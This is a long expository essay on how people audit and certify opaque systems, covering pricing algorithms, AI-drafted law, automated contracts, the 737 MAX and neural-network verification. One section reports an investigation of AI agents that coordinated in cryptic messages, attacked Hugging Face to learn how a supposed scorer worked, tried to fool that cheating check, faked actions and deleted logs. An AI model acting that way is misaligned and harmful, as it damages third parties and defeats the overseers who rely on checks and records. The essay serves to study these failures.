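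The main doubt is whether this could happen outside a simulation, because trial and error is slow. An algorithm that chooses among ten prices and remembers what both firms charged yesterday can face 100 situations, so the table has 1,000 entries. A shop that changed its price once a day would need nearly three years to try each entry once, and it would have to try them more than once. It would also lose money on many of the experiments, and its products, customers and rivals would change in the meantime.

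A company could avoid the wait by training its program in a simulated market or by changing prices every few minutes. But a program that learned to cooperate with one simulated rival might not cooperate with a different one in a real market. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, a 2020 policy article, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues say that companies already use pricing algorithms widely, and that algorithmic collusion is a real risk whose seriousness is still difficult to assess.

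### 70,000 messages and files

Language models can also coordinate in words without anyone telling them to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another. In five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

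OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate what the agents had been doing. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the three had six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent had done and the reasoning it had written along the way.

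At first the investigators had far fewer transcripts. After their second visit, the 285 or so they had been studying turned out to cover only about 30% of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. To test whether it was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that posted the message in 93 cases and a likely author in six more.

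No one could have read all of this in six days. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At two million tokens each, one transcript would take a person about 100 hours to read, and all 1,300 about 65 working years. So the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which were often also hard to follow.

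The investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol making serious mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to accept agents' own views of what they were doing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had given harmful code a misleadingly innocent description. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, though the investigators noticed no lies.

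Even so, they learned much about why the agents acted as they did. The test mistakenly included many tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents given these tasks wrote that a scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and they worked together on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the scorer worked. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this cheating check, which OpenAI had never set up.

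The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 cited helping the other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. In all the transcripts, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

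They could also trace much of the coordination. One agent started the main message board to ask for help with an impossible task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a larger budget took over its notes and began assigning work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. Nobody at OpenAI had assigned these roles, but one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the coordination.

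The messages were hard for people to read. The first one on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`, which meant roughly that the agent saw no way to finish its task and wanted suggestions. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately. METR suggests this was because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, so they shared context that a human reader lacked.

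The investigators did not know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. OpenAI had left some questions out of the investigation, including how training had produced the behaviour and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR acknowledges that an inquiry into root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

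### Records and reruns

Calvano and colleagues had the easiest job because they could record every price and every number in their programs' tables. They could also rerun the market with one thing changed, which is the most direct way to find out whether it matters.

Nobody can rerun the afternoon of 6 May 2010 without the fund's sale, because a realistic model of the market would need the trading strategies of thousands of accounts, and firms keep those secret. Engineers could do something like this for the 2003 blackout because they knew the physics of the grid. The exchange's records gave the time of each trade to the second and the accounts on both sides, and the regulators could interview the firms. From this they could establish the order of events in detail, but not how much the fund, the high-frequency traders and Sarao had each contributed.

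Unlike the regulators, METR could read reasons the agents had written down as they worked. But the transcripts did not give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They also could not rerun the events, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either.

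The agents could also tamper with the evidence, whereas a trader cannot edit the exchange's record of a trade. At least 96 transcripts contained actions or results that an agent had faked. The investigators found only small, obvious tests among these fakes, but they might have missed better ones. Many agents also edited or deleted the logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR used because OpenAI had recorded those separately.

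## Laws and contracts drafted by machines

People need to be able to understand the law because everyone has to obey it. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king called Rex who fails to make law in eight ways. Among other mistakes, he keeps his rules secret, words them so obscurely that nobody can follow them, and changes them so often that his subjects can't keep up. Fuller concluded that law has to be public, clear and reasonably constant, because otherwise people cannot use it to decide what to do.

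No country meets these requirements perfectly. Most people have never read the laws that bind them, and they depend on lawyers when something goes wrong. They can still understand the law in a limited sense, as long as they can reach a lawyer who understands it.

### Statutes before AI

*Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) measured the federal statutes of the United States and Germany from 1994 to 2018. It counted words, structural units (such as chapters, sections and paragraphs), and references between provisions.

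| | US 1994 | US 2018 | Germany 1994 | Germany 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (millions) | 14.0 | 21.2 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Units (thousands) | 452.4 | 828.1 | 120.6 | 161.4 |
| References (thousands) | 58.0 | 88.6 | 76.9 | 139.1 |

The American statutes of 2018 would take about 35 working weeks to read at 250 words a minute. They had grown by only about 300,000 words a year, or 20 hours of reading. The amount of new text was larger, because these figures leave out words that replaced old ones. Still, a full-time reader could probably have kept up with the volume of new text.

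Katz and colleagues think that frequent cross-references and finely divided text both make the law harder to navigate, because a reader has to collect a rule from several places. In 2018 German statutes contained a reference about every 53 words. Section 40 of the German Civil Code, which lists the rules an association may change for itself, has two sentences and cites eight other sections. American statutes contained a reference only about every 240 words, but their drafters had split the text into many more pieces.

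Counting laws would have missed most of this growth. Germany had around 1,550 federal acts of more than a paragraph in 1994 and around 1,600 in 2018, but their text grew by 64%. Much of the growth in both countries came from social welfare and taxation, so a government could not easily reverse it without giving up things people want.

These figures cover only statutes, but *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021) applied similar methods to both statutes and agency regulations. Neither study tested readers, so neither can show how much less people understand than they did in 1994.

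### Why legal language is hard

A contract may be hard to read because its ideas are unfamiliar or because its sentences are badly built. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) tried to separate these explanations in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*. They compared contracts totaling about 3.5 million words, according to MIT News, with newspaper articles, film scripts, academic papers and other writing. The contracts contained far more rare words, passive verbs, unusual capitalization and clauses in the middle of other clauses.

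Here is an invented example of the last habit: "The deposit that the tenant whom the agent contacted paid is refundable." It means that an agent contacted a tenant, the tenant paid a deposit, and the deposit is refundable. The legal idea is simple, but the reader has to keep the deposit and the tenant in mind while waiting for their verbs.

The researchers then gave 108 people contract excerpts with and without these features. People remembered and understood less when the features were present, even if they were experienced readers, and the embedded clauses hurt memory most. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from strain on working memory, which better sentences would relieve. Better sentences would not make the ideas themselves easy, because someone can follow the sentence "the landlord must act reasonably" and still not know what a court would think reasonable.

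Lawyers don't seem to like the style either. Gibson told MIT News that lawyers in a 2023 study "overwhelmingly always wanted plain English". Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* attributes the style's survival mainly to convenience and tradition, since lawyers copy from old templates.

Copying cannot fully explain why legal texts are convoluted. *Even laypeople use legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024) reports two experiments in which 286 people wrote legal texts. They wrote more convoluted sentences for official laws than for unofficial texts with equally complex content, whether they wrote from scratch or in stages. The paper compares the style to a magic spell, whose strange wording signals its power. An AI system trained on existing statutes has presumably learned this style too, though its users can tell it to write plainly.

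### The Emirates' plan

On 14 April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a plan to use AI throughout lawmaking. Al Khawaldeh (2025) reported in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws* that the system would help write new laws and review existing ones. It would also track the effects of laws on the economy and society, recommend changes, and link federal and local laws to court rulings and official procedures in a single map (Middle East AI News, *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem*). The government expected lawmaking, from research and drafting to evaluation and enactment, to become up to 70% faster (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet*).

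Later announcements concern plans and institutions. At Davos in January 2026, the UAE government presented a white paper, written with the AI company Presight and the consultancy PwC, about moving from a "static rulebook" to a "living" system (Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026)). On 14 June it announced a federal authority, reporting to the cabinet, that combines AI oversight, digital government and data regulation (Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026)). A list of laws the system has helped draft, with officials' corrections marked, would be better evidence of what it does.

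A new Regulatory Intelligence Office, under the cabinet's General Secretariat, leads the system's design and use. The law firm BSA Law titled its commentary *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight*, but oversight can mean anything from a lawyer comparing every clause with the old law to an official approving a summary. Suppose, hypothetically, that a law used to take 100 working days, including 30 for officials to read and debate the draft. If the whole process now takes 30 days, they must either spend less time on the draft or leave no time for anything else.

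A person who drafts a law learns why each clause is there. When a member of parliament asks why clause 14 has an exception, the drafter can usually answer. If an AI system wrote the clause, an official who wants to defend it has to work out a reason afterwards, and that may not be the reason the exception was included.

Speed also affects how stable the law is. A 70% cut in the time needed to pass a law would let the same staff pass more than three times as many. A "living" rulebook might correct mistakes quickly, but a shopkeeper who learned the rules in January would have to keep checking whether they still applied.

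### Plain language and consistency checks

AI could also make the law easier to find and understand. The experiments on legal language suggest that it could simplify many sentences without changing what they require. It could map related laws and rulings, which would help people find the scattered provisions that Katz and colleagues describe. People who cannot afford a lawyer could ask it questions at any hour.

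Consistency checks look especially promising. Germany's 1,600 acts form nearly 1.3 million pairs, far too many for officials to compare by hand. When a system reports that two provisions conflict, a lawyer can read both and decide, losing an hour if the report is wrong. If the system misses a conflict, the law is no worse than before, unless officials have stopped looking for conflicts because they trust the system.

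Mistakes in summaries can be hard to notice. Section 40 of the German Civil Code lets an association's articles override certain rules, but its second sentence makes an exception for section 34. A summary that left out that sentence would be shorter and clearer, but it would be wrong, and a reader who relied on it would still have to obey the original.

The errors in GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis for METR and in Meta's translated textbooks are a reason for caution about summaries of laws, though neither case measures accuracy on statutes. A direct test would give people a summary, ask them what the law requires in particular cases, and compare their answers with those of lawyers who had read the full text. Governments could avoid relying on summaries by making the plain-language version the official text, but lawyers would then have to check that it preserved every exception.

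### A command for every situation

Lawmakers often choose between a rule and a standard. A rule such as "no faster than 50 km/h" is clear, but it is too strict on an empty road and too lax in fog. A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" suits every road, but a driver may learn what it required only when a court decides the case. Montana once used this standard. It led to many lawsuits, and the state's Supreme Court struck it down because it gave drivers too little notice of their duties, according to Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*.

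In *The Death of Rules and Standards*, Casey and Niblett (2017) expect technology to remove lawmakers' need to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would set a goal, and machines would turn it into a vast catalogue of simple commands, or "micro-directives", one for each situation. A person facing a legal choice would receive the command that applied to her.

A speed limit could vary by driver and moment and still be easy to understand. Suppose parliament requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see. The distance a car needs is

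v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is how hard the car can brake. If two drivers can each see 60 metres ahead, one who reacts in a second on a dry road (a = 7 metres per second squared) may drive at about 82 km/h. One who takes two seconds on a wet road (a = 4) may drive at only 55. The slower driver can find out why her limit is lower, work out what it will be when the road dries, and object that her reactions are faster than the system assumes.

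Suppose parliament sets only a maximum risk of a crash. A model trained on millions of journeys estimates the risk from hundreds of measurements, and the dashboard displays the highest speed that keeps it within that maximum. It shows 47, and a minute later 52. The driver knows exactly how fast she may go, unlike drivers in Montana when the law there required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. But she can't explain the 47, predict tomorrow's limit, or say what is wrong with it. If her neighbour gets 61 on the same road, she can't tell whether the difference reflects his driving or something that should not count, such as his address. A legal right to an explanation would help her only if someone could explain how the model arrived at the limit.

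Drivers know that an ordinary speed limit applies to everyone and will probably be the same tomorrow, and they can campaign to change it, even though most don't know why it is 50 rather than 45. When a model sets the limit, an engineer who retrains it changes the law for every driver without a vote.

Publishing the catalogue would not solve this. Twenty yes-or-no conditions give 1,048,576 situations. At 20 words per command, the catalogue for this one limit would be about as long as all the American federal statutes of 2018.

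The next step might be a car that cannot exceed the speed limit. In *The Death of Law*, Lucy calls this kind of control technological management and argues that it will end modern law's distinctive way of judging people. If a driver cannot speed, a court has nothing to judge, and she also cannot break the limit on the way to a hospital and explain herself afterwards.

### A sale at 250 times the market price

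Programs already make binding contracts without a person seeing the terms. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether such contracts were still binding when the price was absurd.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of its market-making trades, the standing offers that other people trade against. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days the existing orders ran down.

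On 19 April the exchange's software used the few remaining orders to value the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether. The valuation indicated that they might be unable to repay, so the software automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. One of the sellers was B2C2, whose program based its prices on other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, a director who had written almost all of the program, had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoins per ether for when there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades B2C2 sold about 309 ether, normally worth around 12 bitcoins, for 3,092 bitcoins.

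Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and most of the appeal judges agreed.

Each step was easy to reconstruct, because the programs had followed their instructions. Applying the law was harder, because it depends on what the parties knew. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side is mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knows it. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. But nobody on either side knew about these trades until they were over.

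Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting in person, where nobody would have agreed to such a price. The majority called this comparison "wholly artificial", since the parties had chosen to trade through programs. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input, and it could do only what Boonen had programmed. So the judges examined his state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit such a mistake.

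They found that he had not. He had included the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he had already lowered it from "a very high number" to 50 and then to 10. To know of the customers' mistake, he would have had to foresee the chain of events that began with the passwords. The majority also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, which is different from a mistake about the terms of a contract.

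Jonathan Mance, who dissented, thought any human trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. Boonen evidently did, because the next morning he sent Quoine an email headed "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Mance would have allowed Quoine to undo the trades, since nobody else had yet relied on them.

### When no programmer chose the price

Suppose B2C2 had instead used a program that learned by trial and error, like the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues simulated. The program might have discovered that asking 10 bitcoins in an empty market occasionally pays very well. Its programmer could then truthfully say that he had never heard of the price, and so had not known that only a mistaken buyer would accept it. On a simple reading of the majority's test, the customers would lose again, and a firm would be better protected from such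 claims the less it understood its own program.

The trial judge had predicted that the law would need to develop for a computer with "a mind of its own". The law firm Kingsley Napley (2019) pointed out that the case would have been much harder if Boonen had not set the price limits himself, or if a whole team had written the software. Cheong and Zou criticise the appeal court for avoiding the question of non-deterministic programs.

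Determinism may be the wrong test, though. A trained model can give the same output for the same input without its developers knowing what it will charge in an empty market. The judges could answer their question because Boonen had picked the number 10 and could explain why.

The majority's test treats deliberate blindness as knowledge, and it counts anything that the people running a program learn before the contract is made. Under this test, a court might decide that a reasonable firm would have tried its program in an empty market before using it. Judges would then have to settle how much testing is reasonable, a question better suited to engineers than to contract lawyers.

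Mance's approach avoids the problem, because a judge can ask what a person would have thought of the trade without needing to know how the program arrived at it. But traders could not be sure that an unusually profitable deal would stand. The approach also works best when there is a market price for comparison. If two AI agents negotiate a 60-page supply contract that contains a strange clause, a judge may find it much harder to tell whether the clause is a mistake or a concession made in return for something else.

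The UK Supreme Court has expressed confidence that judges who can find the governing mind of a corporation can do the same for robots (SCL's *Explainable machine learning* (2020)). But a corporation has directors who can give evidence about what they intended. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, acknowledges that it may be difficult to explain an autonomous system's actions or trace them to any party's will. Its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a template for national laws, covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems and has a separate article on unexpected actions. In August 2025 the European Commission was considering whether to build on the model law or offer voluntary contract terms instead (Bertuzzi, 2025).

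Companies can also settle the question in advance by agreeing to cancel any trade too far from the market price. Quoine had tried something like this four weeks before the trades, when it posted a warning on its website that it might cancel transactions at an "aberrant value". The trial judge held that the warning had never become part of its contract with B2C2.

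## Certifying aircraft and AI models without understanding them

A certificate is meant to settle, before a product is used, whether people may rely on it. An authorised body issues it after examining certain evidence and finding that the product meets certain requirements. Nobody at that body has to understand the whole product, and with an airliner nobody could, but someone there has to understand enough to ask for the right evidence.

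The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on the two planes. Neither crash involved AI. People wrote the software that was central to both crashes, and what it did can be explained in a few sentences.

### Software that pushed the nose down

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by tilting a surface on the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one of them, according to the House Committee on Transportation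 and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff.

The day before the Indonesian crash, a mechanic replaced this sensor. The replacement gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, told the crew to use the switches that cut power to the tail surface, and they landed safely. The captain logged several warnings but didn't mention the switches, so the next crew didn't know what had saved the previous flight. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before that crew lost control. In Ethiopia, false readings triggered it four times in six minutes.

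Boeing had first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds. Its safety case relied on pilots to correct a false activation. Boeing assumed they would need one second to notice the problem and three to react, in line with FAA guidance for test flights. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

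After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review the certification. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), found that no study supported the four seconds. Test pilots know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond, even when they expected the event. Boeing had not classed MCAS as needing an assessment of how crews would cope with it, so nobody designed tests of this.

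### What reached the regulator

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but Boeing's descriptions of it were scattered across several documents that went to separate groups at the agency. Some of the main documents did not mention that MCAS had been extended to low speeds. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing also had not submitted certification documents on its changes to MCAS, according to an earlier government timeline reported in AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). The description of MCAS was removed from the pilots' manual while the manual was still a draft, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of the system either.

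The rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to see. The 737 dates from 1967, so Boeing had to show only that the parts it changed, and the parts affected by those changes, met the requirements. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged and unaffected, so they fell outside the process, even though a false reading could now move the tail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that certification also cover anything that affects the changed parts.

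The FAA also let Boeing employees approve much of the work on its behalf, which is legal and common around the world. It initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans, and more later. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* gives a figure of 87% by 2016, citing the government audit. The FAA at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, then delegated those too. Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500 people. The FAA office supervising it had 45, including 24 engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing programme. The review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Boeing's procedures also required them to try to settle difficulties internally before going to the FAA's engineers.

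The audit by the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. So the certificate correctly showed that they had followed the process, but it gave passengers much less assurance than they probably assumed. The watchdog still lists its recommendation to update the rule for modified aircraft as open.

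The opacity of MCAS was avoidable, like that of the secret formula in the loan example. An engineer with all the documents could have explained the system, and the reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. Some AI systems present a harder problem because engineers cannot explain them even with full documentation.

### From requirements to code

Engineers assure conventional aviation software by breaking each requirement for the aircraft into smaller ones, until each is specific enough to program and test. Suppose, to invent an example, that a system must not push the nose down when its two sensors differ by more than 5 degrees. A programmer might write:

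```
if abs(left - right) > 5:
    nose_down_command = 0
```

A reviewer can trace the requirement to these lines, and the lines to tests with differences of 4.9, 5 and 5.1 degrees. The reviewer can also trace each line of code back to the requirement it serves. A line that serves none may be a mistake or part of a function that nobody has assessed. The method lets one person check another's work piece by piece, but it can't supply a requirement that nobody thought of.

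A trained neural network has no such lines. Training sets all its numbers together, and one number may affect the response to every input, so a reviewer cannot point to the ones that implement the 5-degree rule. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), acknowledges that it may be difficult to fully describe such a system's behaviour by passing requirements down in the conventional way.

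EASA therefore wants evidence about the data and training as well as the finished model. A developer would have to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data represent them, and test the model on new cases and disturbed inputs. It would also have to monitor the system in service. The FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones had a problem that did not show up in their ordinary scores. A check of the data could have caught it, but only if someone had thought to look for strong cyclones.

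The agency sorts aviation AI into four levels. Level 0 is automated analysis with no link to decisions, level 1 assists people, level 2 cooperates with them, and level 3 operates with little or no real-time human intervention. The agency also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the role given to that person is realistic. The same question applies to Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

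Most of this is still a proposal. EASA published draft specifications in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The comment period closed in March, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and EASA has not yet published its replies. A second proposal will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA opened a consultation on guidance for level 3 systems and for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

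### Ten properties of a collision-avoidance system

Researchers can sometimes prove that a small neural network never makes a particular kind of mistake. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system in development that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. It originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They tried replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total.

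Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. It selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and how soon the two aircraft will lose their vertical separation.

Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network might still give bad advice between the tested points. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a program that can rule this out for a whole range of inputs. Each network contains 300 units that either output zero or pass their input on unchanged. If we knew which units were outputting zero, the rest would be simple linear arithmetic, but there are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations, too many to check one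 by one. The program searches for an input that breaks a stated property, and considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to. If it rules out every such input, the property holds throughout the range.

The researchers checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Held in 41 networks, unfinished in 4 |
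| Similar conditions | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held in 1, failed in 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two properties) | Never "clear of conflict" | Both held in all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Held in 1 |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Unfinished in 1 |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Failed in 1 |
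| Three other specific regions | Consistent advice | Each held in 1 |

The 35 failures turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, and the property the researchers had written did not allow for this. The other failure was a real disagreement with the original table, which they planned to correct by retraining the network.

The researchers also checked whether small changes to five arbitrary inputs could alter one network's advice. Some inputs tolerated larger changes than others. They could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on smaller networks.

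These proofs cover single pieces of advice, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them, during which both aircraft move and one network may hand over to another. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the whole sequence and reached the conclusion in its title. The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. If a sensor reports an intruder in the wrong place, as the sensor on the MAX reported the wrong angle, a network can satisfy every property and still give dangerous advice. Finally, the program used rounded arithmetic for speed, and the researchers did not claim that this guaranteed correct answers.

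The method is also slow. Checking the first property took about four and a half days of computing, for networks with only about 13,000 adjustable numbers each (a count from *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022)). *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the on-or-off choices make the search grow exponentially. Better methods may handle larger networks, but people would still have to state what they want proved. "Intruder directly ahead" can be written as a range of distances and angles, but nobody has a comparable formula for "does not deceive the user".

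### Auditing frontier models

Outsiders who examine frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time) therefore rely mostly on tests and records, and how much they learn depends on their access. METR's investigators at first had only part of the record of the Hugging Face attack, much as the FAA had received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis. An aviation regulator could adapt METR's random check for missing records by picking a function of the aircraft and asking for every document that mentions it.

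The FAA could have refused to certify the MAX until it had those documents, whereas METR's investigators were at OpenAI by invitation. They could publish their findings, but investigating an incident afterward is not the same as certifying that a model is safe to release.

They also relied on one of OpenAI's models to do most of the reading, and OpenAI had used AI to review its August proofs. A model can read far more than a person, but a second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a piece of work contains 100 errors and each reviewer misses one in ten. If their misses are unrelated, the two together leave about one error. If the second is a copy of the first and misses the same errors, they leave ten, the same as one reviewer would. FirstEnergy's backup server failed for a similar reason.

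An auditor can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting known errors and counting how many each reviewer finds. This test works for the kinds of error the auditor can think of, but it is less informative if a model has a reason to conceal what it finds, which METR could not rule out.

### Substitutes for understanding

Certifiers who cannot understand a system have several other ways to judge or control it:

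| Substitute | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Faults in the conditions that someone tries | Rare faults, untried conditions, and systems that behave differently when tested |
| Process checks | Skipped steps, missing records, unsuitable training data | Wrong assumptions that everyone applied correctly |
| Proofs of narrow properties | Any violation within the stated range | Everything outside that range, false inputs, and badly chosen properties |
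| Incident reports | Faults that nobody imagined | Unreported faults, and any fault before it first causes trouble |
| Liability | Nothing directly, but it gives firms a reason to look | Harm that nobody can trace to a firm, or that exceeds what the firm can pay |

Combining checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. On the 737 MAX, a wrong assumption about pilots could pass through the design, the safety assessment and the test flights because all three used similar reaction times. The reviewers also found that Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, which pilots must use once they have cut power to the electric trim. More sessions in that simulator would not have shown how hard the wheel was to turn.

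Incident reports can expose such an assumption, but only if someone interprets them correctly and in time. The Indonesian captain's log entry left out the most useful fact. Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered that the flight manual be changed to tell crews how to handle a runaway tail surface. The MAX kept flying, and a second one crashed four months later.

How liability affects a firm's behavior depends on what the law rewards. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle two FAA cases, both of which included allegations of undue pressure on its delegated staff. That is a small sum compared with the $22 billion worth of 737s that Lion Air, the Indonesian airline, had once ordered. Compensation for a crash can cost a company much more, but only after people have died. If courts also excuse a firm for not knowing what its program would do, as they might under one reading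 of the *Quoine* judgment, liability could even discourage the firm from finding out.

### Would test results be enough?

People who defend certifying things that nobody understands usually argue that it has been done safely for a long time. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In a clinical trial, researchers give a drug to some patients chosen at random and compare them with the rest. If the treated patients do better, doctors have good reason to use the drug, even if nobody knows how it works. A regulator that insisted on a full explanation would keep useful medicines from sick people.

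This argument carries over well to some AI systems. People can test a network that reads eye scans in a trial with real patients, and they can check a weather model's forecasts every day. In both cases they can find out the right answer independently and keep the same model in service for as long as the evidence applies.

This reasoning doesn't carry over to airliners, because regulators never approved them on tests alone. Boeing's safety assessment required the probability of a certain hazardous MCAS failure to be no more than one in ten million per flight hour. By the statistical rule applied earlier to FirstEnergy's alarm software, showing this by testing would take about 30 million hours without a failure, or more than 8,000 years for one aircraft flying ten hours a day.

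Engineers instead calculate such small probabilities from what they know about the parts. Boeing's assessment used a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a particular range of flight conditions, so the system itself could fail as often as once in ten thousand hours:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the first number came from guidance for choosing test flights and did not belong in this calculation. A test could not have revealed that mistake, because finding it required knowing what the number was for.

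General-purpose AI agents also differ from medicines in how much they change. A drug's molecule stays the same, but a developer may update a model every few weeks, and people may give it tasks that no trial included. One patient's bad reaction doesn't usually cause another's, but copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once, or encourage one another, as OpenAI's agents did.

A drug also cannot detect that it is in a trial, whereas OpenAI's agents tried to fool the scorer they thought was checking them. If a model behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking, adding tests it can recognise will make the evidence look stronger without making the model safer. Investigators would then need tests it cannot recognise, or tools that examine its internal workings.

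## Interpretability: what has been explained about the inside of AI models

Interpretability research tries to explain a trained model by examining its internal workings. A developer can read every number in its model and record every step of the arithmetic, but mostly doesn't know what the numbers mean. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in April 2025 called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Thompson's evolved circuit is a small precedent, though he couldn't inspect it as completely as a developer can inspect a model.

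A language model turns text into lists of numbers, transforms them in a series of layers, and then scores every possible next word. A neuron is a unit within a layer that outputs one number. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, partly, it seems, because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. This makes research much harder than it would be if one neuron stood for Texas and another for rhyme.

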